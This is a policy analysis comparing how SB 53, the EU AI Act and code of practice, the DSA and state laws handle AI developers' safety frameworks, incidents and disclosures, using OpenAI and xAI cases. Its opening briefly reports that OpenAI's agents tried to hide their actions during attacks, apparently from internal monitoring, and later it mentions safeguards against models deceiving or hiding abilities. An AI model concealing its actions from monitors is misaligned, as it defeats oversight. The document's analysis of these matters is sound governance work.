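According to KJZZ, OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing during the summer's attacks. If they were hiding it from OpenAI's own monitoring, and if this demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk, a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had to report it. The state evidently disagreed.

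KQED reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks for a test. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the public that it was running models without those filters.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to the statement in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might partly serve to hinder competitors. The amendment could still be a good one, but OpenAI's wording concerns monitoring, and a company could comply without disclosing that it had lowered a safeguard.

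Wiener told KQED after the attack that he still considered the law strong, but by September, according to Pho, he was saying it had been a mistake to adopt a narrower bill. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, agrees that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Its definition of a serious incident is much wider than California's. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, with no minimum number of victims.

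The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. As Zhu describes, they must assess their safety framework at least once a year, explain how and why it changed in a changelog with each update, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days. But the public may get only a summary, and only when publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce a risk.

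Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the full EU code of practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the European Commission. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Meta must still obey the AI Act, but companies that don't sign give up the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

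The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms such as X to assess the risks of their services every year, and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content, violence against women and harm to children.

European fines can also be far larger. Under the AI Act, a provider of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

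### New York, Illinois and the deadlines compared

Ziosi notes that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting incidents and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, which could provide some of the checking that SB 53 lacks.

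In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI. The order doesn't repeal SB 53, but by its own terms SB 53 doesn't apply if Congress passes a law that overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, framework | Material modification | 30 days | The developer's website | Yes, apart from redactions |
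| SB 53, model report | New or substantially modified frontier model | By release | The developer's website | Yes, apart from redactions |
| SB 53, incident | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour notice | No; the office must produce an anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
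| SB 53, internal use | Assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| EU code, framework | Any update | Five business days | AI Office | At most a summary |
| AI Act, incident | Serious incident | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not automatically |
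| Digital Services Act | Each year, and before a critical new feature | Before the feature launches | European Commission and a national regulator | Yes, but later and with confidential parts removed |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident, from 2027 | 72 hours | New York State | Not automatically |

The public may have to wait 30 days for a developer's reasons for changing its framework. Regulators hear about incidents sooner, often in confidence. Confidentiality is reasonable because an incident report may describe a weakness that attackers could still use. But it leaves the public dependent on the regulator to notice if a developer's own decision caused the incident.

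### xAI's image limits under each rule

In 2025 xAI dropped its rule against labelling sexual material, added a "spicy" preset to its image generator and put an edit button on pictures across X. Users then made huge numbers of sexualised images of real people. Most of these events happened before SB 53 took effect, so the table applies all the rules as if they were already in force.

| Event | SB 53 | AI Act and code | Digital Services Act |
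|---|---|---|---|
| xAI drops the labelling rule | No disclosure | Possibly an updated risk report to the AI Office | No disclosure of the decision itself |
| xAI adds the "spicy" preset | At most a statement of use restrictions | Possibly an updated risk report | An assessment if X offers the feature and the risk is critical |
| X adds the edit button | Probably no disclosure | Possibly an updated risk report | A risk assessment before launch |
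| Users make the images | No incident report | Possibly a serious-incident report | Coverage in the next annual assessment |

SB 53 covers almost none of this because of how it defines catastrophic risk. Undressing someone in a photo doesn't involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime committed by an unsupervised model or a loss of control. The victims may suffer badly, but their humiliation doesn't count as bodily injury. xAI would therefore not have had to mention sexual images in its framework, justify looser limits or report the flood of images as an incident. The ban on false statements would also not apply to promises of "zero tolerance" for child exploitation, because it covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework.

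One clause of SB 53, unrelated to catastrophe, requires a developer to state the general restrictions on a frontier model's use when it releases a new or substantially modified one. If xAI had released the preset with such a model, outsiders could have compared its stated restrictions with the previous ones. But xAI could have kept a written ban on deepfakes while its filters let them through, and its image generator may not legally count as a frontier model.

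The AI Act comes closer, because sexualised pictures of real people can violate EU privacy and data protection rules. The code, whose safety chapter xAI signed, also lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples of content risks to consider. These duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. xAI could argue that its image generator was trained with fewer, or that the violations came from users rather than the model.

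The Digital Services Act fits best because it regulates the service, whatever model is behind it. The edit button worked on strangers' photos, so it is hard to see how X could have considered the risk minor. The Commission is still examining whether X properly assessed that risk. The Act requires platforms to assess a feature's risks, but it doesn't require them to publish each decision about what staff may label.

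No rule in the table would have required xAI to tell the public that it had reversed its labelling policy. The staff who warned about sexual images would probably have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law, because they were not reporting a catastrophic risk.

### Complaints and enforcement so far

The Midas Project made the first prominent complaint under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Nolan (2026) describes both sides' arguments in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

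OpenAI had classed the model as High risk for cybersecurity, the first time it had put a model in that category. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI had apparently not put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when a High cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model hadn't shown that ability in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it admitted that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project countered that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work.

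OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the new model's system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. OpenAI admits the model's High rating, but the violation is still only an allegation.

Companies have to interpret their own policies, because nobody can foresee every case when writing one. But a developer that can decide what a promise means on the day it releases a model can narrow the promise without modifying the framework or justifying a change. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so a court would still have to decide what OpenAI had promised.

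The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of late November 2026, it does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. In a separate lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, California is seeking "abatement", a remedy for public nuisances.

Other states have used their general powers too. In an August 2026 letter, a group of attorneys general complained to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General and others, 2026). The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under a consumer protection law and wants to hold Altman personally liable for harm to Floridians. A personal claim might influence an executive more than a $1 million fine paid by the company, though Florida still has to prove its case.

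The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission does not appear to have announced a penalty against any of the developers under those rules.

### System cards, securities filings and the White House accord

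SB 53 lets developers include the required model report in a system card, so part of a document they once published voluntarily is now required. Developers may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. System cards remain most useful for new models, because a company can change a prompt or filter many times before it publishes the next card.

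Securities law covers a wider range of harms than SB 53, but it protects investors. A company selling shares to the public must disclose risks that would matter to a reasonable investor, whether they involve weapons, lawsuits or sexual images. SpaceX therefore warned investors that inquiries into Grok's images could make it lose access to some markets. But a company can describe such inquiries accurately without explaining which safeguard it lowered or who asked for the change.

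Investors can also miss a specific problem in a long list of possible ones, and Anthropic's list of risks filled 93 pages. But American courts have allowed shareholders to sue companies that described a danger as hypothetical after it had already happened. A publicly traded developer that knows a loosened filter has caused costly harm takes a legal risk if it only warns that filters "may" fail. If the filter has harmed only people outside the company and hasn't affected the value of its shares, securities law may not require the developer to disclose anything.

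On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could find undocumented changes that no other outsider would notice. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk its reputation and its relationship with the government.

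### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware, and internal tools and systems, according to The Wall Street Journal. They could, for example, record how a filter works when they arrive and later check whether anyone has weakened it.

OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings. Some redactions may be necessary, since a report on a weak defence can help attackers, but readers can't judge how important the missing findings are.

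The two groups had already examined OpenAI's internal records on the Hugging Face attack, in an investigation they called "brief". People inside OpenAI disagreed over how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outside groups, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. Both concerns are reasonable, but OpenAI made the final decision even though it was the company under examination.

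SB 53 requires large developers to disclose to what extent third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. It doesn't guarantee the evaluators any particular access or the right to publish. Its rules on explaining redactions apply to documents a developer publishes to comply with the law, and these don't normally include an evaluator's own report. Developers could easily follow the same rules voluntarily when they redact evaluators' reports, by stating what kind of finding they removed and why.

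### A list of every changed commitment

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a safety commitment, say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, and let readers check that description against the text. A redline would also satisfy the proposed requirement. California currently asks developers why a framework changed, and the EU's code also covers how it changed, but a company can answer both in general terms.

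For example, Anthropic could have written, "Removed: our rule that we fully test any model substantially more capable than the last one we fully tested." Readers would then know what to ask about. But a few paragraphs on why the company wanted a more flexible policy may be enough to satisfy SB 53.

Little evidence so far suggests that the duty to justify changes has made revisions clearer. By Zhu's strict measure, developers did not clearly state 60% of material changes in revisions made before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in those made afterwards. These figures come from only three earlier revisions and five later ones, too few to show that the law made matters worse.

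Describing the changes would take a large developer little work. Zhu counted 86 material changes in Anthropic's largest recent revision. If each took half an hour to describe, the full list would take one person 43 hours, or about a week, at a company that spends billions on computing. Lawyers would add to the cost, because a mistake in the list could become a false statement. The burden would be heavier for smaller developers, but SB 53 already limits its framework duties to companies with large revenues.

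Listing the changes between two published frameworks would add little security risk, because anyone can already compare them. The risk would be much greater if the duty also covered unpublished filters or monitoring, because attackers could learn from a public notice that a virus filter had been loosened and know when to try. A confidential notice to a regulator would make more sense in those cases, though the regulator would need staff who can tell important changes from routine ones.

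The most serious drawback of requiring disclosure is that companies may promise less. A developer that promises only to "manage risks responsibly" would have almost no changes to list, unlike one with 100 precise commitments. SB 53 already creates this incentive, since a company can be fined for breaking a specific promise, but it is much harder to catch a company breaking a vague one. Google DeepMind has already removed the "2x" threshold from its framework, and xAI has removed its 50% limit on dishonesty.

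A listing duty would make companies acknowledge such a deletion, but only once. After that, the company's lists would be shorter because its framework was vaguer, and it might look more consistent than a rival that kept updating detailed promises. To prevent this, lawmakers would also have to require some minimum content, such as a stated limit on acceptable risk and the tests a developer will run before release. That would go further than a listing duty, because the state would decide part of what companies must promise.

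A list of changes still seems worth the effort for published frameworks. The EU could try this without a new law, since the AI Office already receives each signatory's updates and could compare the versions itself. California lawmakers would need to amend SB 53 to require a list as well as a justification.
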